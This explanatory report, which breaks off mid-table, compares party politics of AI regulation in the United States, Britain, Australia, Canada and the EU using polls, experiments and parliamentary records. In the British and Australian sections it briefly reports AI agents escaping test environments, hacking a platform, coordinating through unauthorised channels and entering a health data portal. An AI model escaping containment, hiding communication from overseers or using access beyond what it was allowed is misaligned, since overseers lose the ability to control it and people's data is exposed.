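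According to *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026), another of the institute's reports found that voters of both parties heavily favoured stronger standards, including safety tests before release. Polls by groups that campaign for regulation tend to describe a particular safeguard and the danger it would prevent, which may draw in Republicans who dislike "regulation" in general. But friendly wording does not fully explain the Republican majorities, because Annenberg and Quinnipiac, which do not campaign on AI, found them too. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that majorities of both parties favoured five proposals before Congress even after respondents were told that regulation might harm innovation.

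Voters had not decided which party was better on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 20% said Republicans would handle AI better and 19% said Democrats (The Washington Times, 2026). Another 33% thought both parties were inadequate, and 24% saw little difference between them.

The partisan gap was much larger when the question named politicians. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey, but more than twice the gap on whether there was too little regulation. However, comparing two politicians is different from judging a policy, and Democrats may have expected Harris to do better at everything.

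### If leaders divide first

Political scientists have long suspected that many voters take their positions from politicians. The standard account is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that most people have no finished opinions. They pick up messages from politicians and the media, reject those they recognise as contrary to their loyalties, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind.

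On this account, when leaders agree, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to accept the shared view. When leaders disagree, Democrats and Republicans who follow politics closely each accept their own side's message and move apart, while people who pay little attention change less.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people several times to test which comes first, a voter's position on a policy or their choice of candidate. One of his cases was the 2000 presidential campaign, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Lenz found that many voters learned their preferred candidate's position on this proposal and then adopted it. He found little sign that voters switched to the candidate who agreed with them.

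If American leaders divided over AI before voters did, the partisan gap among voters should have started small and grown as the parties' positions became known, with the fastest growth among people who follow politics closely. Quinnipiac's published tables do not break down responses by party and attention to politics together, so they cannot show whether the gap grew fastest in that group.

Party cues do not always work. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of opinion on immigration, draws on earlier research to suggest that they work better when the issue is complex, when people know little about politics, and when the cue resembles what they already believe. AI safety is complex, but a Republican voter who already distrusts AI companies may ignore a Republican leader who praises them.

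### What the experiments can show

In a direct test, researchers would show randomly chosen people the same AI safety proposal and tell only some of them which party supports it. No published experiment appears to have done this.

The closest experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), told some respondents about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republicans, then asked them about AI regulation and an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI. This design tests whether people excuse their own party's misconduct, not whether they follow its advice. A registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, was due to finish in November 2026. It asks participants to think about their own identity but does not tell them where the parties stand.

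An experiment on trade deals comes closer in method. Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, described an imaginary trade agreement between the United States and Britain to 964 volunteers in March 2023. A control group read only the description. The others also read that most Democrats in Congress, most Republicans in Congress, or most members of both parties supported or opposed it.

Opposition from a respondent's own party reduced support for the agreement by 22 percentage points. Opposition from both parties reduced it by 15 points, and endorsement by the other party reduced it by 10. Endorsement by the respondent's own party had no detectable effect, perhaps because about 80% of respondents already supported the agreement, which left little room for an increase.

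Ma and Miles repeated the test that July with 974 people and three policies. Negative cues again reduced support for a trade deal, this time with Japan. But no party cue had a detectable effect on support for an income tax cut or for looser rules on employing teenagers. Ma and Miles suggest that people could judge for themselves whether the tax cut would help them and already had moral views about teenage work, but were unsure who would lose from a trade deal.

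Preemption is probably more like the trade deal. Few voters know what a federal override of state AI laws would contain, so opposition from their own party could sway them. Testing dangerous models may be more like teenage work, since people can have a moral view on it without knowing any details. If so, party leaders could move their voters a long way on the design of AI law and much less on whether to have safeguards. But this is only an analogy, and the volunteers in these experiments were not a representative sample of Americans.

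The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that campaigns against preemption, tested messages about AI itself. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 people, with large samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Respondents read statements by five well-known people, without their names:

- 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment.
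- 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man.
- 38% agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI could greatly improve life by speeding up science.
- 35% agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, that the country must cut red tape to help its companies win.
- 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed.

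Because the statements were anonymous, the results show which arguments appeal to people but not how party cues affect them. A second version with the names attached would have tested this. For example, if Republicans had agreed with Hawley's words more often when told that a Republican senator had said them, the difference would have measured the effect of his name.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that did use party labels. Each respondent considered one Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress who took one position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Support for preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, including among Trump-aligned voters, but did not hurt them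 elsewhere.

This result fits poorly with a simple version of the cue theory. Republican leaders had already tried twice to pass preemption, so the most loyally Republican states should have been the safest places to support it. Perhaps voters there had not noticed what their leaders wanted, or cared more about their own states' right to make laws. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. It also measured what people said about their votes, which Toscano and Stone themselves advise taking "with a grain of salt".

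Public opinion on AI rules can change. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages to read about AI's effects on the environment. People who read positive messages became less supportive of regulation, but the experiment was about the environment, not political parties.

### Have American voters sorted by party since 2025?

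The best evidence comes from comparing two Quinnipiac University polls. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,562 adults on 3–7 April 2025, and a March 2026 poll asked several of the same questions.

| Answer | Democrats, 2025 → 2026 | Republicans, 2025 → 2026 | Party gap, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 83% → 88% | 57% → 59% | 26 → 29 points |
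| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 50% → 59% | 46% → 52% | 4 → 7 points |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 65% → 78% | 51% → 61% | 14 → 17 points |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 81% → 84% | 69% → 67% | 12 → 17 points |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 37% → 54% | 29% → 35% | 8 → 19 points |

Most of these gaps widened only slightly. If each poll included about 400 members of each party, chance could change the gap on regulation by about 8 points in either direction, so a 3-point change is not evidence of sorting, though it doesn't rule out a modest change. Republicans did not turn against regulation in the first year of Trump's second term. Independents moved the most, with the share saying the government was not doing enough rising from 67% to 80%.

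The last row is different because Democrats became much more likely to think that the people leading AI do not represent them, while Republicans became only a little more likely to think so. The gap grew by 11 points, slightly more than chance would usually produce, but one or two changes of that size are likely by chance on a long questionnaire. An even larger change nearly closed another gap. In 2025, 31% of employed Democrats and 16% of employed Republicans were concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete. By 2026, the figures were 24% and 26%.

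Other polls suggest that voters are dividing over the industry. Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats viewed them much less favourably, The Washington Times (2026) reported from that year's Axios Harris survey of company reputations. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, according to Axios (2026). As recently as June 2025, almost equal shares of Republicans (50%) and Democrats (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025) in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

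Voters show early signs of sorting by party in how they feel about AI and the companies that make it. That would fit the cue theory, since Trump spent 2025 praising the industry and appearing with its leaders. But the partisan gap on whether government should regulate AI more was already large and has barely changed. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

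### Voters in other countries

Voters could explain the contrast between countries only if Americans were unusually divided. The experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* shows little sign of that. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature separately. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people or to promote innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and was either national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

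Across all seven countries, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Respondents in these three countries also preferred government authority to rules made by technology firms. Americans differed from the other two groups mainly in having no clear preference for international rules.

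The researchers had expected left-leaning people to prefer government authority more strongly, but found no such difference. Left–right ideology did not shape preferences over regulatory design in general or predict whether people thought AI needed regulation at all, and what people thought of the risks mattered more.

This finding does not show that American voters are united. The researchers measured ideology with three questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, but someone's views on public ownership are only a rough guide to their party. Combining the answers from all seven countries could also hide a gap between American Democrats and Republicans. The experiment also left out frontier AI and gave respondents no party cues.

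*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians which suggests that division over AI may grow. Borwein and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups by what they thought AI would do to jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred help with retraining. These beliefs aligned with existing political preferences in North America, and the researchers warned that politicians could easily exploit them.

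The survey covered the economy, not catastrophic risk, but it included Canada, where the main parties have not organised against each other on AI safety. If Canadian voters are similarly divided, then divisions among voters alone are not enough to split the parties.

American voters could still have contributed to the polarization. Republican voters have been less supportive of AI regulation than Democratic voters since at least Biden's presidency, when 71% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats called federal regulation important, according to Kasperowicz. Republican politicians therefore risked less opposition from their own supporters by opposing new rules than Democrats would have. But most Republican voters wanted more regulation, so politicians who were simply following them would have moved towards the Democrats.

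Republicans in Congress evidently saw little electoral risk in disappointing those voters. After Trump's order against state AI laws, several House Republicans told NOTUS that they did not expect it to lose their party seats. One of them, Byron Donalds of Florida, opposed a blanket federal ban on state laws but doubted that people would vote against Republicans over it. Members of Congress who expect no punishment at the polls are free to follow the president, their donors or their own beliefs.

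## What parties did in parliamentary democracies: Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union

British politicians have also regulated AI less than their voters say they want. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones cited a finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Britain has no such regulator. In the same debate, the Labour government resisted a new AI law, and Conservatives disagreed with one another about whether to have one (Parallel Parliament, 2026, an unofficial transcript).

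In the United States, by contrast, most of the resistance comes from one party. Parties in Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union have not split this way, in some places because they agree and in others because nobody has made them choose.

### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour promised binding rules in its manifesto and made a similar commitment in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws. The King's Speech of May 2026 included no bill to create such rules. Instead, the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test products in controlled trials called "sandboxes". Clement-Jones objected that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers could permanently disapply a law after a successful trial.

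In the June debate Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, asked why Labour had changed its approach. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that AI has many uses and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. The government therefore wants to regulate most AI at the point of use, and in January 2026 it asked 19 regulators for plans to support safe innovation.

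Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, thought this approach missed the main danger. He said that Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because of what it could do, but that a more profit-driven company might not be so careful. Watson's objection is persuasive for frontier AI. A medical regulator can check a diagnostic tool that a hospital wants to buy, but no British regulator is responsible for a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally.

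The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had made none by mid-October, according to Rough. When peers pressed for a law in July, the government said it would "legislate where we need to", as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. When one peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia, which was adopting mandatory standards for AI, the minister replied by listing investments in infrastructure and skills.

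### Where the British parties stand

The Conservatives have criticised Labour mainly for being indecisive. In a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, their spokesman Ben Spencer complained that Labour had repeatedly delayed the law it had promised and that the uncertainty was discouraging investment (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But he did not ask the government to keep its promise, and he warned against copying the European Union's approach. He also called it "naive at best" to expect hostile states to observe international agreements on AI.

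Lord Markham, who closed for the Conservatives in the June 2026 debate, took a similar position. He wanted controls on some dangers, including AI that passes on knowledge of biological weapons. But he called AI "a winner-takes-all world", in which a country that restricted itself could be left at the mercy of others. He preferred to make each existing regulator responsible for AI in its own field, which is close to Labour's policy.

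The other five Conservatives in that debate covered almost the whole range of opinion:

- Lord Holmes, who had secured the debate, wanted a general AI law immediately.
- Lord Black called legislation "long overdue", though his main concern was copyright.
- Lord Harper supported a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles.
- Baroness Harding wanted a public commission first, like the one that examined human embryology in the 1980s, but said that doing nothing was "really dangerous".
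- Lord Young opposed new red tape, which he thought would protect large companies from smaller rivals. He preferred an international system based on the First Amendment and developed with the United States.

Only Young sounded much like an American opponent of regulation. Being a Conservative was a poor guide to a speaker's view. Labour peers also differed from their own government. Baroness Alexander asked it to consider mandatory testing before release and an oversight body, and said the issues were "too big for us to play politics with".

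The Liberal Democrats have asked for a law more consistently. In the December debate, their spokeswoman Victoria Collins asked, "When will the AI Bill come to Parliament?" She also proposed an international AI safety agency headquartered in Britain. In June Clement-Jones called the binding rules a "manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation", and his colleague Lord McNally suggested that a cross-party committee examine a draft bill.

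Counting signatures allows a more systematic comparison of the parties. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, asks politicians to support a statement calling on the government to deliver the rules it promised. In May 2026, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed 44 members of the House of Commons among its supporters. The table compares the number of supporters from each party with the number of seats the party won in 2024.

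| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The gap between Labour and the Conservatives is about 4 percentage points, because hardly anyone in either party signed. The remaining two signatories belong to parties from Northern Ireland. All the MPs from the Greens and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalists, signed. The clearest difference among British parties over frontier AI is therefore between small parties that want binding rules and two large ones that have mostly not committed themselves.

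Signatures are a rough measure, however. Only one Liberal Democrat MP signed, although the party's spokespeople keep asking for a bill, so the numbers may partly reflect whom ControlAI reached or persuaded. The list also looks more Conservative in the House of Lords, where more than a dozen of the party's peers signed, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

Much less is known about Reform UK, the populist party led by Nigel Farage. In 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which it considers a threat to free speech. That suggests it is suspicious of technology regulation, but it could oppose rules on online speech and still want the government to test dangerous models. Reform won only five seats in 2024, so it gets no official reply in most debates, and its absence from the record is weak evidence that it agrees. It led most national polls in 2025. Lord Tarassenko,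 an independent peer, warned in June that a future government with Trump's views could close the AI Security Institute overnight, because no law protects it.

### British ministers against backbenchers

The open conflict in Britain has been between ministers and backbenchers, the members who hold no government or party post. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a Lords debate on superintelligence on 29 January 2026. Lloyd, replying for the government, thanked him as her "noble friend", the customary term for a party colleague (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She rejected a call for an international moratorium, arguing that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

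The pressure grew after a series of incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

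Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, updated Parliament three days later. His written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), described agents that had broken out of isolated test environments and coordinated through unauthorised channels. The AI Security Institute had reported an incident of its own. Narayan said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented these cases, but that there could be a significant risk to the public if AI advanced faster than methods of controlling it. He listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents, but did not announce a law on frontier developers.

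The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an ordinary MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Sobel had argued in PoliticsHome that nobody, including the country that built it, would be able to control such a system once it existed. The government said that his bill was not the "right approach" but left room for narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Without government support, such a bill has little chance of becoming law.

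On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the proposed ban on superintelligence and seek an international agreement. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Support for an American ban has come from a narrower political range. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both countries, and the American politicians most associated with the idea, Sanders and Casar, are both on the left. However, the British signatories made up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

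Narayan then argued at Labour's autumn conference that legislation was unnecessary because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer who said that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from its owners, which is different from being forbidden to train.

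The government moved a little further in October. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister told Parliament that he was considering changes to a cybersecurity bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover the risk of losing control of AI. Organisations might, for example, have to report near misses. But the bill is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and water, so any new duties could fall on the organisations that run them rather than on the companies that build frontier models. A taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting directly to Burnham, would lead the wider work.

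Committees of MPs and peers wanted the government to do more. The human rights committee made 20 recommendations on AI law, including a duty of due diligence on developers (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a more detailed plan for frontier AI, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including that the government has no legal power to inspect a model before release, companies have no duty to report incidents, and nobody can order a company to stop deploying a dangerous model. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to their models.

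The business committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, and none from Reform UK. Its report is evidence that members of different parties could work together on a demanding plan, but weaker evidence of the parties' positions. Commons committees try to agree because unanimous reports carry more weight, and members' support for a report does not commit their party leaders. The government must respond to such a report but does not have to follow it.

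Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate on 19 November to call for binding rules and limits on the most advanced AI. It was the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced a Commons debate with the same aims for 26 October, so the November debate may have been the first only in the main chamber. MPs gave the subject little time before the autumn of 2026, while committees of the US House of Representatives had approved 11 AI bills that summer.

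By the end of November Burnham sounded more worried than his ministers had in the spring. He told a Commons committee on 30 November that the AI Security Institute had warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the transcript from the business committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He proposed four principles:

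- Humans should stay in control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- Policy should aim to get the most benefit from AI.

Burnham presented these principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. He also credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with founding the institute. It is hard to imagine Trump thanking Biden for his AI policy. But crediting Sunak was easy because both parties support the institute, and it does not show that the Conservatives would vote for a law based on Burnham's principles.

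### Australia

Australia's Labor government changed direction twice. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. In December 2025 it set these aside in its National AI Plan, relying instead on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. By July 2026 it was again planning mandatory standards, according to the question in the House of Lords. On 10 November 2026 it announced safeguards and a regulator, after an OpenAI model entered a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

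The same party held office throughout, so a change of governing party cannot explain these reversals. The order of events suggests that the incident made a difference, though the plan for mandatory standards predated the announcement. It is also easier to agree about an AI system that gets into health records than about a warning of superintelligence, because voters can see the harm without accepting any theory about where AI is heading.

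A Senate vote on Labor's safeguards should show the parties' views better than their first reactions, because an announcement does not force any of them to decide. Labor does not have a majority in the Senate, but it can pass a law with the votes of either the conservative Coalition or the Greens. If Labor passes its safeguards with the Coalition, the two main parties will have agreed to act. If it has to rely on the Greens while the Coalition and One Nation, a right-wing populist party, vote against, Australia will have a party split much like the American one.

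### Canada

Canada tried to pass a general AI law earlier than Britain or Australia. In June 2022 the Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which also covered privacy. The Act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. It died without a final vote in the House of Commons in January 2025, when Parliament was suspended after Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister.

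Conservatives objected that the Act left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so Parliament could not know what it was approving, and that it put enforcement under the minister responsible for promoting the industry. Civil society groups that wanted stronger rules made much the same complaints. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative and one of the MPs who took most interest in AI, helped found a cross-party group on emerging technology in 2023.

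After the Liberals won the 2025 election under Mark Carney, they became more cautious about regulating AI. Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. This brought the government closer to the Conservatives without a negotiation between them. The Conservatives still objected to Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026.

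The Canadian record therefore does not support a claim of consensus well. The main opposition did dispute the government's proposals, and the 2022 Act never reached a final vote partly because the bill moved slowly and the parliamentary session ended. However, the arguments against the Act were about how it was drafted and who would enforce it, unlike those of American Republicans who reject federal regulation in principle.

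### The European Union

Of the four, only the European Union has passed a law that places duties on frontier AI developers. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole, and report serious incidents.

Of the four, the European Union is the least like an ordinary parliamentary state. The European Commission, which proposes laws, does not represent a governing party with a majority in the European Parliament. National governments must also approve most laws. Members of the European Parliament sit in groups made up of many national parties, and they can vote against their group without bringing down a government.

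The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Support extended beyond the political centre. The centre-right, centre-left, liberal and green groups held 491 of the 705 seats, so at least 32 votes in favour came from other members.

The populist right did not vote against the Act as a bloc. The two groups to the right of the centre-right, which included most of the populist parties, had 127 members. Only 46 members of the whole Parliament voted against the Act, so at least 81 members of those two groups supported it, abstained or stayed away. Ambassadors from all 27 member states endorsed the text in February 2024, including those from the right-wing governments of Giorgia Meloni in Italy and Viktor Orbán in Hungary.

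The main dispute over frontier AI in the European Union was between governments, and it did not divide left from right. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for large general-purpose models, preferring codes of conduct. France had a centrist government, Germany a coalition led by the centre-left, and Italy one led by the populist right. France and Germany both had AI companies that they hoped would compete with American ones, which fits the idea that countries fight harder over rules when their own companies would have to obey them.

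The 2026 amendment to the AI Act is a less direct test of partisan division. It began as a Commission proposal in November 2025 to postpone duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as software for choosing job applicants. Members of the European Parliament could disagree about that delay while agreeing about catastrophic risk, so their votes would not measure division over AI safety in the narrow sense.

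The American House's AI task force endorsed its recommendations unanimously in 2024, so comparing Europe's agreement that year with America's quarrels in 2026 would exaggerate the difference. The European Union did go much further than recommendations, though, since its members agreed to duties that companies can be fined for breaking.

### Agreement to act and agreement to wait

The European Union's 2024 AI law is the best example of parties agreeing to act. Its supporters, who ranged from greens to some of the populist right, backed binding rules in a recorded vote. Australia's parties may be moving towards such an agreement, but they have not yet faced a similar vote.

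Britain's two largest parties have mostly agreed to wait before legislating on AI. Neither front bench has committed to the law the business committee wants, and both support existing regulators and the AI Security Institute. Their shared caution has left the argument to backbenchers, committee chairs and smaller parties. Canada also waited, but only after the government failed to pass a law the Conservatives had criticised.

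In Britain, much of the apparent consensus comes from the lack of votes. The rules for the December 2025 debate did not allow a vote on its subject, and it ended with MPs agreeing to the motion "That this House has considered AI safety", which committed them to no position. The Lords debate in June was a question to the government and also ended without a vote. A government bill would have forced Conservative leaders to decide whether Lord Holmes or Lord Young spoke for the party, and Labour leaders to choose between their rebels and their ministers.

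A bill could also provoke organised industry opposition, as Colorado's insurance bill did before the parties there divided over it. British parties may be calm about frontier AI because there has not yet been a bill from which particular companies could work out what it would cost them.

Low stakes explain less of the British case. If Narayan is right that nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a ban would cost British companies almost nothing, yet the government refused to support one. Ministers evidently saw other drawbacks, and Conservatives worry about falling behind in defence and business. Low stakes may help explain why the refusal did not become a dispute between the parties, since few British jobs or companies depended on the decision.

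The four places still differ from the United States, but by less than the absence of public quarrels suggests. The main parties have not split along party lines in a final vote on frontier AI in any of them, and only the European Union has held such a vote. A British bill based on Burnham's principles, or a vote on Australia's safeguards, would show whether the others have avoided polarization or only postponed it.

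## Presidential government and party discipline: theory and cross-national tests

British and Australian governments can usually decide whether their plans for frontier AI become a bill and reach a vote. American presidents have no such control over Congress, but they can make policy by executive order. Political scientists have argued for decades about how these arrangements affect conflict between parties. In the case of AI, the argument is that the American constitution led people to associate safety policy with one president, which gave the other party a reason to oppose it.

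### From separate elections to a cancelled order

Because Americans elect their president and Congress separately, one party can win the White House while the other controls one or both chambers. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The opposing party has little reason to supply the votes the president's party lacks, since the president would get most of the credit.

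The president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. The policy is also identified with one president, so each party comes to defend or attack it as part of that president's record.

Biden's AI order fits this pattern. Republicans controlled the House when he issued it without Congress in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But Trump also made AI policy mostly by order, even though Republicans held the presidency and both chambers from January 2025. The Senate's 60-vote rule and disagreements among Republicans hindered legislation, and neither obstacle results from electing the president separately from the legislature.

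The 2021 change of president is harder to reconcile with the argument. Trump had signed an order in February 2019 to promote American leadership in AI and another in December 2020 on how federal agencies should use it. Biden left both in force. The constitution was the same in 2021 as in 2025, so something else must explain why Trump, unlike Biden, cancelled his predecessor's main AI order.

The general theory goes back to the political scientist Juan Linz's *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), which argued that a president and a legislature can both claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle settles which is right. The winner of a presidential election also takes the whole executive for a fixed term, so the losers must wait years for another chance. Linz wanted to explain why democracies collapse, especially in Latin America. He treated the United States as an exception,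 partly because its loosely organised parties let a president win votes from opposition legislators. American parties have become much more cohesive since then.

In *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, Mainwaring and Shugart largely agreed with Linz but rejected his claim that presidential systems are winner-take-all. A British party with a majority in the House of Commons controls both the executive and the legislature, while the party that loses an American presidential election may still hold a chamber of Congress. If they are right, a change of government could produce sharper policy reversals in Britain than in the United States.

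*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) compared countries by counting their "veto players", the people or bodies who must agree to a change of policy. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president. Britain has one when a single party controls the Commons, but a parliamentary country with a three-party coalition may have three. Policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows, their aims diverge, and each becomes more united internally.

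Veto players can block a bill without belonging to hostile parties, so this theory explains why Congress has passed no frontier AI law better than it explains why the parties disagree. It also helps interpret Labour's decision to keep the Conservatives' AI institute in 2024. No other veto player would have stopped Labour from closing the institute, so Labour kept it by choice.

The best evidence that presidents themselves divide parties comes from outside AI. In *Dividers, Not Uniters* (2008), Frances Lee studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that senators divided more by party on subjects on the president's agenda than on comparable subjects that were not. A senator who helps the president pass a bill also helps the president's party look competent, whatever the bill contains. The same effect could have divided the parties on AI after October 2023, but it would apply to almost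 any subject a president takes up.

### What party discipline hides and what it speeds up

A lost confidence vote can bring down a parliamentary government, so its supporters have a strong reason to vote together even on bills they dislike. Leaders also control promotions and can expel rebels. In July 2024, for example, Labour suspended seven of its MPs from the parliamentary party for voting against the government on child benefits.

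John Carey and Matthew Shugart explained why legislators in some countries can afford to defy their leaders. Their *Incentives to Cultivate a Personal Vote* (1995) ranks electoral systems by how much a candidate gains from a personal reputation as distinct from the party's. The ranking depends on a few features of the rules:

- **Control of the ballot:** whether party leaders decide who may run under the party's name.
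- **Pooling of votes:** whether a vote for one candidate also helps other candidates from the party.
- **Type of vote:** whether voters choose a party, several candidates or just one.
- **Seats per district:** more seats make a personal reputation more valuable where candidates of the same party compete for votes, and less valuable where leaders fix the order of the list.

British and American legislators both represent single-member districts, so the main difference between them is who controls party nominations. A British party can refuse to let an MP stand again as its candidate. American voters choose the parties' candidates in primary elections, so a senator who is popular at home can ignore the leadership. Josh Hawley can therefore join a Democrat in sponsoring an AI bill that Republican leaders do not bring to a vote.

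Weak party discipline should therefore reduce polarization in one way, by letting members cooperate across party lines. The Republican dissenters on AI could not have acted so freely under British party discipline. But weak discipline also lets an ambitious American legislator start a public quarrel that British leaders would have kept private.

Strong discipline keeps disagreement out of the voting record and lets a leader change a whole party's position at once. When ministers let Labour's promise of binding rules for frontier developers lapse, most of the party's MPs accepted it without public protest. A Conservative or Labour leader who decided to fight over AI safety could probably bring most of the party along just as quickly, as Australian party leaders have done over climate policy.

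Trump has some of this power without a confidence vote, because Republican legislators fear that he will endorse a challenger in their primary. But Republican senators' negotiations over catastrophic risks in September 2026 showed that his power has limits.

The American evidence also counts against the idea that undisciplined members caused the split. The Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, and House Republicans put the ban on state AI laws in their main budget bill. The party leadership was behind both moves, while the members who broke ranks mostly wanted more cooperation with Democrats.

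### Separating presidentialism from other American features

The United States has a separately elected president, two dominant parties, primaries and federalism. Any of these could contribute to a split over AI, and other countries combine them differently.

| Country | Separately elected president | Two dominant parties or blocs | State-run primaries | Federal system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
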